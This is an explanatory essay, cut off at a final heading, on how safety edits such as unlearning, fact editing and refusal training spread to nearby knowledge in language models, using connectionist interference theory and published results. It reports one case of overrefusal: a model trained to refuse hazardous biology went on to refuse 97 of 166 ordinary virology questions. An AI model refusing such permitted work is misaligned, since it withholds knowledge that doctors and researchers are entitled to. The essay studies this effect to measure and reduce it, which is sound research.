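# What connectionist research on interference predicts about the spread of safety edits in language models

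## What a safety edit is and why it can change other things

A safety edit is a change to a trained language model's weights, meant to remove or alter one piece of knowledge or one behaviour. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds to text. Developers edit them to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, to correct a fact, or to make the model decline certain requests. Training a new model from scratch could achieve the same, but few could afford to do that for every correction. An edit changes the existing weights instead, and everything else the model can do depends on those weights too.

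Removing hazardous biology is a much-studied safety edit. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a stand-in for knowledge that would help an attacker. They then edited Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Accuracy on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. But accuracy on introductory virology, which the team had hoped to preserve, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing. Doctors and vaccine researchers need virology, and the college biology score gave no sign of this loss.

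### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Each unit has an activation, which is its output for the current input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next until someone trains or edits the network.

Training changes the network's weights in gradient steps. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers a low probability. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. Examples outside the batch don't affect the slope, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on other examples.

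Most networks use distributed representations rather than separate units for each fact. Each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit serves many items, so changing a weight to learn one item also affects the output for others. Interference is the change that learning one item causes in the network's output for another. It should be greater between items with high overlap, meaning that their internal patterns are similar. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns that are perpendicular.

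Hazardous and harmless biology overlap in this sense as well as in subject matter. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, point out that the facts behind vaccine development also lower the barrier to biological threats. They recorded the activations of a fine-tuned 14-billion-weight model as it read both sorts of question and projected them onto two dimensions. Of the ordinary virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. (Two dimensions out of 5,120 give only a rough picture, and questions that coincide in the projection may lie apart in the full space.)

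Present-day language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream, a shared channel through which all the layers communicate. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens: in "The Space Needle is in downtown", attention can carry what the model has retrieved at "Needle" forward to the last word, where it must predict the next one. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately, multiplying its vector by one weight matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. One block of the model thus computes

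new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It then converts these scores into probabilities.

Many units share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the units in the layers below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. An edit to one layer also changes what all later layers read, so unedited parts of the model can behave differently.

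### Three kinds of edit

Model editing changes a specific fact in a model by making a small, calculated change to its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the example of making a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts, they garbled the subject's name in 1,000 statements, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, were decisive. Meng and colleagues treat such a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The activation pattern for "Space Needle" is the key, and the value is the output that the weights return for it, which makes "Seattle" probable. Their method, ROME, uses a closed-form calculation to change one weight matrix so that the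 key gets a new value and the other stored pairs change as little as possible.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specified knowledge or abilities. The developer supplies a forget set, the examples to remove, and usually a retain set, the examples to preserve. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that each step makes those texts less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model trained with gradient ascent alone soon produces gibberish, because the steps stay the same size even after the text has become improbable. Their alternative, NPO, multiplies the same gradient by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text's probability falls below its level in the original model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe RMU (representation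 misdirection for unlearning) as pushing the model's intermediate activations on forget data towards a random direction while preserving those on retain data. Li and colleagues used an early version of RMU to edit Zephyr-7B. Jin and colleagues stress that all three methods change weights that the model's general abilities also depend on.

Narrow training teaches a model a behaviour without trying to delete the underlying knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on hazardous biology questions paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary material that it should still answer. The trained model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Unlearning harmed performance on the same subject in a different way. When Lee and colleagues asked the virology questions without answer options, a model edited with the unlearning method RMU refused none of them, but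 it answered 24.7% correctly, compared with 34.3% for the unedited model. A count of correct answers does not distinguish refusals from errors, although a user would notice a refusal at once and might never notice an error.

### Reach, and how researchers measure it

An edit's reach is everything it changes. Some of these changes are wanted. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should give Paris as the location however the user words the question, and it should place a visitor to the tower in France. The unwanted changes are collateral damage, and locality is the degree to which an edit leaves everything outside its target unchanged. In one example of poor locality, Meng and colleagues used several methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and two of the methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.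 An edit can also change too little. ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so after a change to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the reversed sentence, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", needs a separate edit.

The simplest measure of an edit's reach is the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Each statement comes with two paraphrases, for which the model's answer should change, and about ten prompts on nearby subjects that share the original answer, for which it should not. For the Space Needle, these prompts would be about other things in Seattle. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

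A score of this kind changes only when the answer flips. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) instead measure the shift in log-probability, which is the absolute change in the logarithm of the original answer's probability after an edit. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the answer stays the same, accuracy does not change, but the log-probability shifts by 0.41.

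Running text has no single right answer, so researchers use perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) divides a passage's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, so a ratio above 1 means that the model predicts the passage worse than it did. The paper computes this ratio for the forget set, for other text from the same domain and for text from distant domains, which shows how the effect falls off with distance. Because a harsher edit does more damage to all text, the paper also divides the logarithm of the ratio on the other text by the logarithm of the ratio on the forget set. The result is near 0 for a selective edit and near 1 for one that worsens prediction of all text equally. Su and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is an imperfect measure, since a model can predict a passage less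 well and still answer questions about it.

These numbers don't show how much change near the target is legitimate. A model never trained on the hazardous papers might also do worse on ordinary virology, since those papers contain some of that knowledge too. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the ideal result of unlearning as a model trained on the retain set alone. Researchers can build that model when the forget set comes from a small later stage of training, as with TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious writers. If a large model learned the material during its main training, retraining without it is usually too expensive.

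With small models, researchers can compare an edited model with one trained without the data the edit targets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the tokens. The tests cover biology, the related fields of medicine, chemistry and earth science, and unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The comparison models are trained on data filtered in two ways. A weak filter removes only the articles labelled as biology, and a strong filter also removes the related fields, because they contain biology too. An edit that harms the related fields may therefore look destructive next to the weakly filtered model but restrained next to the strongly filtered one.

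### What an average score can hide

Many evaluations of unlearning rely on a single score for general ability, often accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *ICCU* (2026) gives its size as roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. On Zephyr-7B, the edit by Li and colleagues lowered the MMLU average only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although accuracy on virology fell by 29.5 points. Virology has only 166 questions, so if every question counts equally, that fall lowers the average by about a third of a point. Getting every virology question wrong would have lowered it by about 0.6 points.

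Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested knowledge closer to what the unlearning targeted. They used a released version of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, which had lowered its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4%. They generated harmless questions from keywords in the hazardous papers and discarded any that the papers would help to answer, which left 105. A second language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. No reply got the lowest grade before unlearning, but 45.7% did afterwards. Replies with that grade are typically incomplete or gibberish. For example, the edited model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. The question set is small and a language model did the grading, but neither is likely to account for so large an increase.

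Tests of factual edits can miss damage in the same way if they use randomly chosen control facts. When Meng and colleagues inserted facts into GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning (ordinary further training, here of a single layer), accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. In CounterFact, the neighbourhood score, which covers facts about related subjects, was 40.4% after fine-tuning, against 78.1% for the unedited model. The two tests use different facts and scoring rules, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Meng and colleagues sensibly conclude that damage is most likely on related subjects, which a random sample from a huge number of facts seldom includes. A tester therefore has to know which facts are close to the target, both in meaning and in the network's own representations.

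### The connectionists and their problem

Connectionists were working on this long before large language models existed. These psychologists and computer scientists, among them David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, modelled memory and thought from the 1980s with small networks of simple units. They valued distributed representations because a network that stores many items in the same weights can apply what it has learned about one item to similar ones. They also wanted their networks to learn one thing after another, as people do, but the shared weights made this difficult. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that training on new material is likely to move the weights away from the values that suited the old material. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues supposed that the effects of these many small changes on earlier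 learning would mostly cancel out, but experiments at the end of the decade showed otherwise.

A network needs plasticity to learn new material and stability to keep what it has already learned. When both depend on the same weights, more of one usually means less of the other. This tradeoff is called the stability-plasticity problem.

Anyone who edits a language model has to strike the same balance. The edit must add a new item, such as a refusal or a false location for a tower, without destroying the old ones. Unlearning deliberately causes the forgetting that connectionists tried to prevent, but only for a few chosen items. Unlike today's models, connectionist networks were small enough for a researcher to test every stored item after every change.

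## Theory: how one change spreads in a linear memory

In 1972 Kohonen and Anderson each described a linear associative memory, which is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one matrix of weights, W, and no nonlinear function. Given a key k, which is a list of numbers, it returns the value Wk. Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as this kind of key-value memory, so the same algebra applies to their edits as well as to early connectionist networks.

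### The overlap formula

Suppose that someone wants to change the output for one key, k_e, by an amount δ, and to change the weights as little as possible. Take first a memory with a single output number, so that W is one row of weights. Its output is the dot product W·k: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The change in the weights, ΔW, must satisfy ΔW·k_e = δ. Any such ΔW has a part that points along k_e and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part does nothing to the output for k_e, so the smallest change leaves it out:

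ΔW = δ k_e / (k_e·k_e)

The same change acts on every other key. For a key k_j, the output shifts by ΔW·k_j, which is

shift for k_j = δ × (k_e·k_j) / (k_e·k_e)

A memory with many outputs has one row of weights for each, and the same fraction applies to every row. When the two keys are equally long, the fraction is their cosine similarity, or overlap, so interference equals overlap times the size of the change. At an overlap of 0 the other item's output does not change, and at 1 it changes as much as the edited item's. A negative overlap moves it in the opposite direction. If the keys differ in length, the fraction is the cosine times the length of k_j divided by the length of k_e, so editing an item with a short key disturbs an item with a long key more than the reverse.

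If a paraphrase and a harmless neighbour both have an overlap of 0.8 with the edited item, both move by 80% of the change, regardless of what they mean. A smaller edit reduces both shifts in proportion, so the two items still move by the same amount.

Ordinary training produces the same pattern. If the loss is the squared error on one item, its gradient with respect to each row of weights is a multiple of k_e, so every training step moves the weights along k_e. The coefficients for the other items stay the same however many steps the training takes on that item alone. Connectionists call this training method the delta rule, and Widrow and Hoff published a version of it in 1960.

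For example, let k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have an overlap of 0.6. The weights W = (1, −0.75) return 1 for k1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for k2. To change the output for k1 to −1, δ must be −2. The smallest weight change that does this is (−2, 0), which makes the weights (−1, −0.75). The output for k2 then falls from 0 to −1.2, although the edit was meant to change only the output for k1.

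### Refitting the old items

This damage is avoidable. The weights (−1, 0.75) return −1 for k1 and still return 0 for k2. Interleaved training, which here means alternating between the two items, finds these weights. After the first edit, correcting k2 back to 0 moves the output for k1 from −1 to −0.28, and correcting k1 again moves the output for k2 to −0.43. Each round leaves 36% (the square of the overlap) of the previous error on k2, so five rounds remove more than 99% of it. More similar items take longer. With an overlap of 0.99, each round removes only about 2% of the error, and removing 99% takes about 230 rounds.

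Sparing k2 also requires a larger change to the weights. The change is now (−2, 1.5), with a length of 2.5 instead of 2. If the overlap were 0.99, the change that spares k2 would be about seven times as long as the smallest change.

ROME calculates the end point of such training in one step. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. The method looks for new weights Ŵ that give the edited key its new value v_e exactly and otherwise make the squared error on the old pairs, ‖ŴK − V‖², as small as possible. If the old weights already fit the old pairs as well as they can, changing them by ΔW adds ‖ΔW K‖² to that error. Minimising this addition gives

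Ŵ = W + δ (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e), where C = KKᵀ and δ = v_e − Wk_e

The matrix C describes how heavily the old keys use each direction. The plain edit moves the weights along k_e, while ROME moves them along C⁻¹k_e, which is tilted away from directions the old keys use heavily and towards those they seldom use. In the two-key example, C⁻¹k1 is (1, −0.75), and the formula gives the interference-free weights (−1, 0.75) in one step.

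The method therefore includes interleaved training, at least for the output of one layer, with C standing in for the old examples. Meng and colleagues computed C once for GPT-2 XL, from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia text. They sampled every kind of token, not only names.

We now add a third key, k3 = (0, 1), for which the original weights return −0.75. Three keys in two dimensions are linearly dependent, and here k2 = 0.6 k1 + 0.8 k3. Because the memory is linear, its output for k2 must be 0.6 times its output for k1 plus 0.8 times its output for k3. Any edit that changes the output for k1 must therefore also change the output for k2, k3 or both. The table compares three ways of changing the output for k1 from 1 to −1.

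| Edit | Change to W | Shift for k2 | Shift for k3 | Sum of squared shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | (−2, 0) | −1.20 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Protect k2 only | (−2, 1.5) | 0 | +1.50 | 2.25 |
| Least squares, C from all three keys | (−2, 0.59) | −0.73 | +0.59 | 0.88 |

The least-squares edit, with coefficients of about 0.37 on k2 and −0.29 on k3, does the least total damage but spreads it over both keys. The edit that caused no interference when there were only two keys does the most harm when there are three, because it protects k2 by moving the weights in the direction of k3, which it does not account for.

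A large model is always in the three-key situation. The keys in a GPT-2 XL layer have 6,400 entries, and ordinary text produces far more than 6,400 different keys. In this situation, ROME minimises the total damage over its Wikipedia sample. Damage to a rare fact close to the target adds almost nothing to that total, so the fact gets little protection.

### Many edits in sequence

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula from one edit to a series. If each edit uses the same C, the shifts simply add up. After n edits, the value that the layer returns for an original fact j has moved by

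p(k_1, k_j) δ_1 + p(k_2, k_j) δ_2 + … + p(k_n, k_j) δ_n, where p(k_i, k_j) = k_iᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i

For a fact that an earlier edit inserted, only the later edits count, so the oldest edits suffer most.

The coefficient p is the same overlap formula applied to rescaled keys. The rescaling, called whitening, multiplies each key by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the directions that most keys share and stretches the rare ones. The keys of two unrelated facts can have a high cosine similarity just because nearly all keys share a large component, and whitening discounts that component. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys do not. Raw cosine similarity is thus the right measure for plain gradient steps on a layer, but it can give a wrong estimate of how far a ROME edit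 spreads.

To measure p in real models, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts from CounterFact that all their models could complete. They recorded the keys at the last token of each subject and computed p for every pair of facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model had non-zero values between different facts. The values peaked sharply at zero and had long tails, so an edit to one fact should barely affect most other facts but seriously damage a few.

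In GPT-J's first layer, p is 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, which would make it impossible to edit one there without the other. It is also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model treats closely related knowledge alike, but tokenisation is a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives the last token of a name before attention has added anything about the earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token would therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever they referred to. The seven pairs with a value of 1.00 all have matching endings, such as "-ovsky", "-baud" or ".1", and the next highest value is only 0.13. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the keys reflect the whole name.

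Hu and colleagues also report that interference weakens as models grow, based on kurtosis, which rises with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. But kurtosis measures only the shape of a distribution, so if every p doubled, interference would double and kurtosis would stay the same. Their lists of the strongest pairs are better evidence. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest value falls from 0.61 in GPT-2 Small to 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.35 in GPT-2 Large.

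The algebra gives a reason to expect the typical coefficient to shrink as layers get wider. If C comes from the same population of keys as the bystanders, the average of p² over all bystanders is 1 divided by the squared length of the edited key after whitening. That squared length averages d, the number of entries in a key, so a typical coefficient is about 1/√d, or 1/80 for a GPT-2 XL layer with its 6,400 entries. Training cannot lower this average much, but it can affect which pairs carry the interference. High kurtosis means that a few pairs carry most of it.

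#### Does interference grow in proportion to the number of edits?

Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly until the model fails. That holds if the successive shifts point the same way. If their signs are random and independent, most of them cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits. Suppose every edit makes a change of the same size and shifts some bystander by 1/80 of that size. If the signs are random, 10,000 edits typically move the bystander by √10,000/80, or 1.25 times the size of one edit. If the shifts all point the same way, the edits move it by 125 times that size.

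Hu and colleagues measured a distribution with a mean of zero, which favours square-root growth for a mixed series of facts. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them, but they did not fit a rate to the curve, so this test does not settle the matter. Linear growth is more plausible for edits that resemble each other, such as a series that installs the same refusal for many questions on one subject, because the keys are similar and δ is nearly the same each time.

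Both calculations assume that δ stays the same size, and in long series it does not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that the smallest change alters the squared size of the weight matrix by exactly

(‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖k_e‖²

The matrix grows whenever the editor writes a longer value than the one it replaces. In measurements, larger weights led the editor to write still longer values, which enlarged the weights again. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, the weights of Llama 3 and GPT-J grew roughly exponentially with the number of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the size of one GPT-J matrix rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits. Cancellation between random signs would have kept the damage modest for a long time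 if the edits had not kept growing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues then stopped the loop by rescaling every new value to the length typical in the unedited model. The editor AlphaEdit, which had collapsed on Llama 3 after about 4,000 edits, lasted through all 20,877 edits in their CounterFact series. The rescaling does not directly separate the keys, so overlap alone cannot explain the earlier collapse.

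It also matters whether edits are made one at a time or together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, either one after another or all together in a single least-squares fit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed by about 2,000 sequential edits, but the joint fit still worked at 10,000. The joint fit had to store the same facts in the same kind of layer, which counts against Hu and colleagues' claim that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Overlap makes interference possible, but the interference builds up to a collapse when each edit ignores the ones before it.

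The mathematics of Liu, Liu and colleagues agrees with this. They derive upper limits on how large the weights can become, assuming that the keys and the required changes stay bounded:

- If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises linearly with the number of edits.
- If C also includes the keys of earlier edits, it rises with the logarithm of that number.
- If every edit amounts to refitting all of them jointly, it stays constant.

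Joint refitting can be done incrementally. For each new fact, the method computes how far earlier edits have already moved that key's output and writes only the remaining difference. On Qwen3-8B, this procedure still inserted 91.3% of facts successfully after 10,000 edits. MMLU accuracy was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. But locality on CounterFact was low, at 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

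### Deleting an example by gradient ascent

The same overlap governs unlearning in a linear model. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, start with linear regression, in which the model predicts a number from a list of features x. They delete one example, x_f, by gradient ascent, and compare the result for a kept example, x_q, with that of a model retrained without x_f. Each ascent step multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where η is the step size. After T steps, the error on the kept example has changed by

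(x_q·x_f) / (x_f·x_f) × [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] × original error on x_f

The fraction is the overlap formula, and the rest is the change in the output for the deleted example. That change grows faster with each step. If each step raises the error by 10%, ten steps add 1.6 times the original error and fifty steps add 116 times.

The loss is the square of the error. In a large dataset the original errors on two examples are almost uncorrelated, so the cross term averages out to nearly nothing and the squared term remains. The expected excess loss on the kept example, compared with retraining, is

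(x_q·x_f)² × c × σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the deleted example and the ascent steps but not on x_q. For examples of equal length, a neighbour with an overlap of 0.9 suffers nine times as much excess loss as one with an overlap of 0.3. Negative overlap does as much harm as positive.

#### What training on the retain set cannot repair

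The usual remedy is to keep training on the retain set during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich analyse this for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts one of two classes. Their unlearning method gives the forgotten examples random labels, which on average push the model's output for them to 0, meaning even odds. They assume at least as many dimensions as examples, a penalty on large weights that approaches zero, and training that runs to completion. Under those conditions, a model trained on the entire retain set during unlearning gives every retained example the same output as a model retrained without the forgotten examples. The two models still differ on new examples that have a component along the forgotten ones.

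The keys from the earlier example show why. Let k1 = (1, 0) be the forgotten item and k2 = (0.6, 0.8) the retained one, whose correct output is 1. Retraining on k2 alone gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), the smallest that fit it. These return 0.6 for k1, which the retrained model has never seen, because the two items are similar. Unlearning instead sets the target output to 0 for k1 and 1 for k2, and the weights (0, 1.25) satisfy both. The output for k2 is still correct, but a new item at (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.75 instead of the retrained model's 0.96. The retain set fixes the output only for its items and their linear combinations, so the false target for k1 still affects the output for other items.

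A high score on the retain set is therefore weak evidence of locality, and a tester needs to check neighbours that the training never used. The example also suggests that a better remedy is to replace the target of 0 with a value closer to the 0.6 that retraining would give. Dolgova and Stich approximate that value by training a small "teacher" model on the retained examples nearest to the forget set and using its predictions as the targets.

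They tested these ideas on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed half of the couches from the training data of a 56-layer network. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all retained training images was 98.6%, against 99.9% for a network retrained without the deleted couches. Accuracy was 66.6% against 99.7% on the retained couches alone, and 31.0% against 49.6% on couches in the test set. Other unlearning methods also generally differed most from retraining on the images most similar to the deleted ones. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the damage crossed class boundaries. When they deleted the 9s, the digits whose representations lay closest to 9 lost the most accuracy.

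A comparison of teachers gives some evidence about the limits of the retain set. All versions trained on every retained image and differed only in the targets that the teacher supplied for the forgotten couches. A teacher trained on randomly chosen images gave poor targets. With it, accuracy on retained couches was 2.1 points lower than with retraining, and accuracy on test couches was 12.0 points lower. With a teacher trained on the nearest images, the shortfalls were 2.2 and 6.6 points. As the theory predicts, better targets hardly mattered for the retained examples but helped with new ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the gap between the two teachers on test couches is only about as large as the variation between runs. These experiments show that damage rises with similarity, but many other curves would fit that as well, so they do not establish the squared relationship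 in a deep network.

### What the linear picture leaves out

The overlap formula is exact for the output of the one matrix that an edit changes, as long as its keys stay the same. But the model's final answer also depends on later layers and on a nonlinear conversion of scores into probabilities. A shift of one logit can change the answer if "Seattle" leads the alternatives by half a logit, but not if it leads by five. The same amount of interference inside the network can therefore cause very different amounts of collateral damage, and facts whose correct answers had only a small lead are the most vulnerable.

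With many layers, overlap between keys is only half of the story. To a first approximation, a small gradient step on item e changes the final output for item j in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which are the slopes of the two outputs with respect to all the weights. Each weight matrix contributes a product of two overlaps:

(k_e·k_j) × (g_e·g_j)

Here g measures how sensitive the final output is to each number in the value that the matrix returns. Two items with identical keys interfere little if later layers use different parts of the value for each. For example, the Space Needle's location and height share a key at the end of its name, but an edit can change the part of the value that makes "Seattle" probable without changing the part that later layers use for the height. The contributions of different layers can also cancel each other.

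The effects of large edits are harder to predict because the representations also move. When an edit changes an early layer, later layers receive different keys from the ones used to compute their own edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues' guarantee that their step-by-step method matches a joint fit holds only if the keys and the required changes stay fixed, and some multi-layer editors violate that condition. In *Norm Anchors*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues recorded the representations of 1,000 unrelated factual prompts during a series of MEMIT edits. The representations had shifted and spread out after 100 edits, and much more so after 500. Unlearning and safety training usually change many layers at once, so the keys start to move with the first step. Overlap measured before an edit should therefore predict the spread of a small change well, but the spread of a large change less reliably.

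## Theory: sparse codes and superposition

Interference in a linear memory grows with the overlap between codes, so an edit should stay more local when the codes overlap less. A sparse code lowers overlap because each item activates only a small share of the units, which leaves two items with few active units in common.

### The arithmetic of sparse codes

Suppose each item activates k of a layer's n units at random. A unit active for one item has a k/n chance of being active for another, so two items share k²/n active units on average. With 500 of 1,000 units active, they share 250, or half of each code. With 20 active, they share 0.4, or 2% of each code. If active units have the value 1 and silent ones 0, the average cosine similarity is also k/n. The smallest edit to one item's output therefore changes another random item's output by, on average, 50% as much in the dense layer and 2% as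 much in the sparse one.

The 2% is spread very unevenly across pairs. With 20 of 1,000 units active for each item, about two thirds of random pairs share no units, so editing one item leaves the other unchanged. Most of the remaining pairs share one unit, and editing one item changes the other by 5%.

This works only if silent units contribute nothing. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987), in *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*, studied Hopfield networks, in which the units connect to one another and each stored pattern should be a stable state. Active units have the value +1 and silent units −1, so two sparse patterns agree on nearly all their silent units. At 2% activity their average cosine is 0.92. The network can retrieve fewer than 1 + 1/a² such patterns, where a is the average value of a unit, so at 2% activity it can retrieve only two, however large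 it is. Subtracting the average from each pattern before storing it solves the problem, much as whitening discounts a component that all keys share.

### Two sparse memories

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, proposed simple alternatives to the hologram as a model of memory. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, worked out the properties of one of them, the Associative Net. It has N input lines crossing N output lines, with an on-off switch at every crossing. To store a pair of messages, one activates M lines on each side and turns on the M² switches where active lines cross. Switches already on stay on. To recall the second message, one activates the first message's M input lines. An output line then fires if its switches at all M of those lines are on.

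The right output lines always fire. A wrong line fires only if other pairs happen to have turned on all M of the switches it needs. If a share P of all switches is on, this has a probability of Pᴹ, so a recall produces about N × Pᴹ wrong lines. Willshaw allowed one wrong line per recall and found that a large net stores the most information when half its switches are on. Then M = log₂N, and

number of pairs = N² ln 2 / M²

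A net with a million lines on each side stores about 1.7 billion pairs of messages if each message has only 20 active lines. If half the lines were active in every message, the net would fill up within a few dozen pairs.

Past the limit, errors rise steeply because the chance of a wrong line firing grows with the twentieth power of P. Storing a third more pairs than the limit turns on 60% of the switches, and each recall then produces about 37 wrong lines along with the 20 right ones. Willshaw simulated a related memory, the Correlograph, which follows similar mathematics. With 1,024 storage elements, its predicted limit was seven pairs, and errors increased sharply beyond that. Overloading impairs the recall of every stored pair rather than erasing particular old ones.

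These figures also determine how much a deletion damages other pairs. Turning off all 400 switches of one pair removes it, but about half of those switches also serve other pairs. About 280 of the 1.7 billion other pairs would each lose one of their 20 output lines. An editor who knew which switches the other pairs use could instead turn off one unshared switch per output line, which would stop the recall without affecting any other pair. But the other 380 switches would stay on, so lowering the firing threshold from 20 to 19 would bring the message back, along with about 20 wrong lines.

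Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, describes a memory that turns dense inputs into sparse codes. Each input is an address of 1,000 bits. The memory has a million storage locations, each with a fixed random address. An input activates the locations whose addresses differ from it in at most 447 bits, which is about 445 locations on average. Two random inputs agree on about half their bits, but they share only about 0.2 activated locations on average (445²/1,000,000).

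To store a word, the memory adds 1 to a counter for each 1-bit and subtracts 1 for each 0-bit, at every active location. To read a word, it adds up the counters at the active locations and checks the sign of each total. With 10,000 words stored, a total contains 445 copies of the right bit and about 2,000 stray bits from other words. The stray bits mostly cancel, leaving noise with a typical size of 53 by Kanerva's formula, so the sign is almost always right. If 99.9% of the bits must be correct, the limit is about 96,000 words, or a tenth of the number of locations. Kanerva advises storing only 1% to 5% as many words as there are locations.

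Kanerva's memory resembles an MLP layer in layout, and storing an item changes only the second matrix, as a ROME edit does. But its middle layer is a thousand times as wide as the input, compared with about four times in a transformer, so a transformer has far less room to separate its items.

### More patterns, but not more information

In 1988 Tsodyks and Feigelman calculated how much sparseness helps a Hopfield network once the average is subtracted. Let f be the share of units active in a pattern and α the number of stored patterns per unit. During recall, the input to a unit that should be active exceeds the input to one that should be silent by 1. The other patterns add noise with a variance of αf. To keep wrongly active units fewer than rightly active ones, the chance that noise alone activates a silent unit must be less than f. For normally distributed noise and a threshold close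 to 1, this requires roughly

α < 1 / (2 f |ln f|)

With 2% of units active, the limit is about 6 patterns per unit, and with 0.1% active it is about 72. Kanerva gives a limit of 0.15 patterns per unit for an ordinary Hopfield network with half its units active.

The gain from sparsity comes from the output side. Once the average is subtracted, random codes have a typical overlap of 1/√n whether they are sparse or dense. But a sparse pattern requires a large output at only a few units, so it interferes little with most units.

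Sparse patterns also contain less information. A pattern with half of 1,000 units active can carry 1,000 bits, and one with 2% active carries about 141. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, therefore measure capacity both as a number of patterns and in bits per connection. In the formula above, the increase in the number of patterns cancels the loss of information per pattern, so the network stores about 0.72 bits per connection at any low level of activity. Keeler, in *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, found that total information is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant for Kanerva's memory and for Hopfield-type networks. Sparse coding therefore lets a network keep more items apart only if each item contains less information.

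### What separation costs

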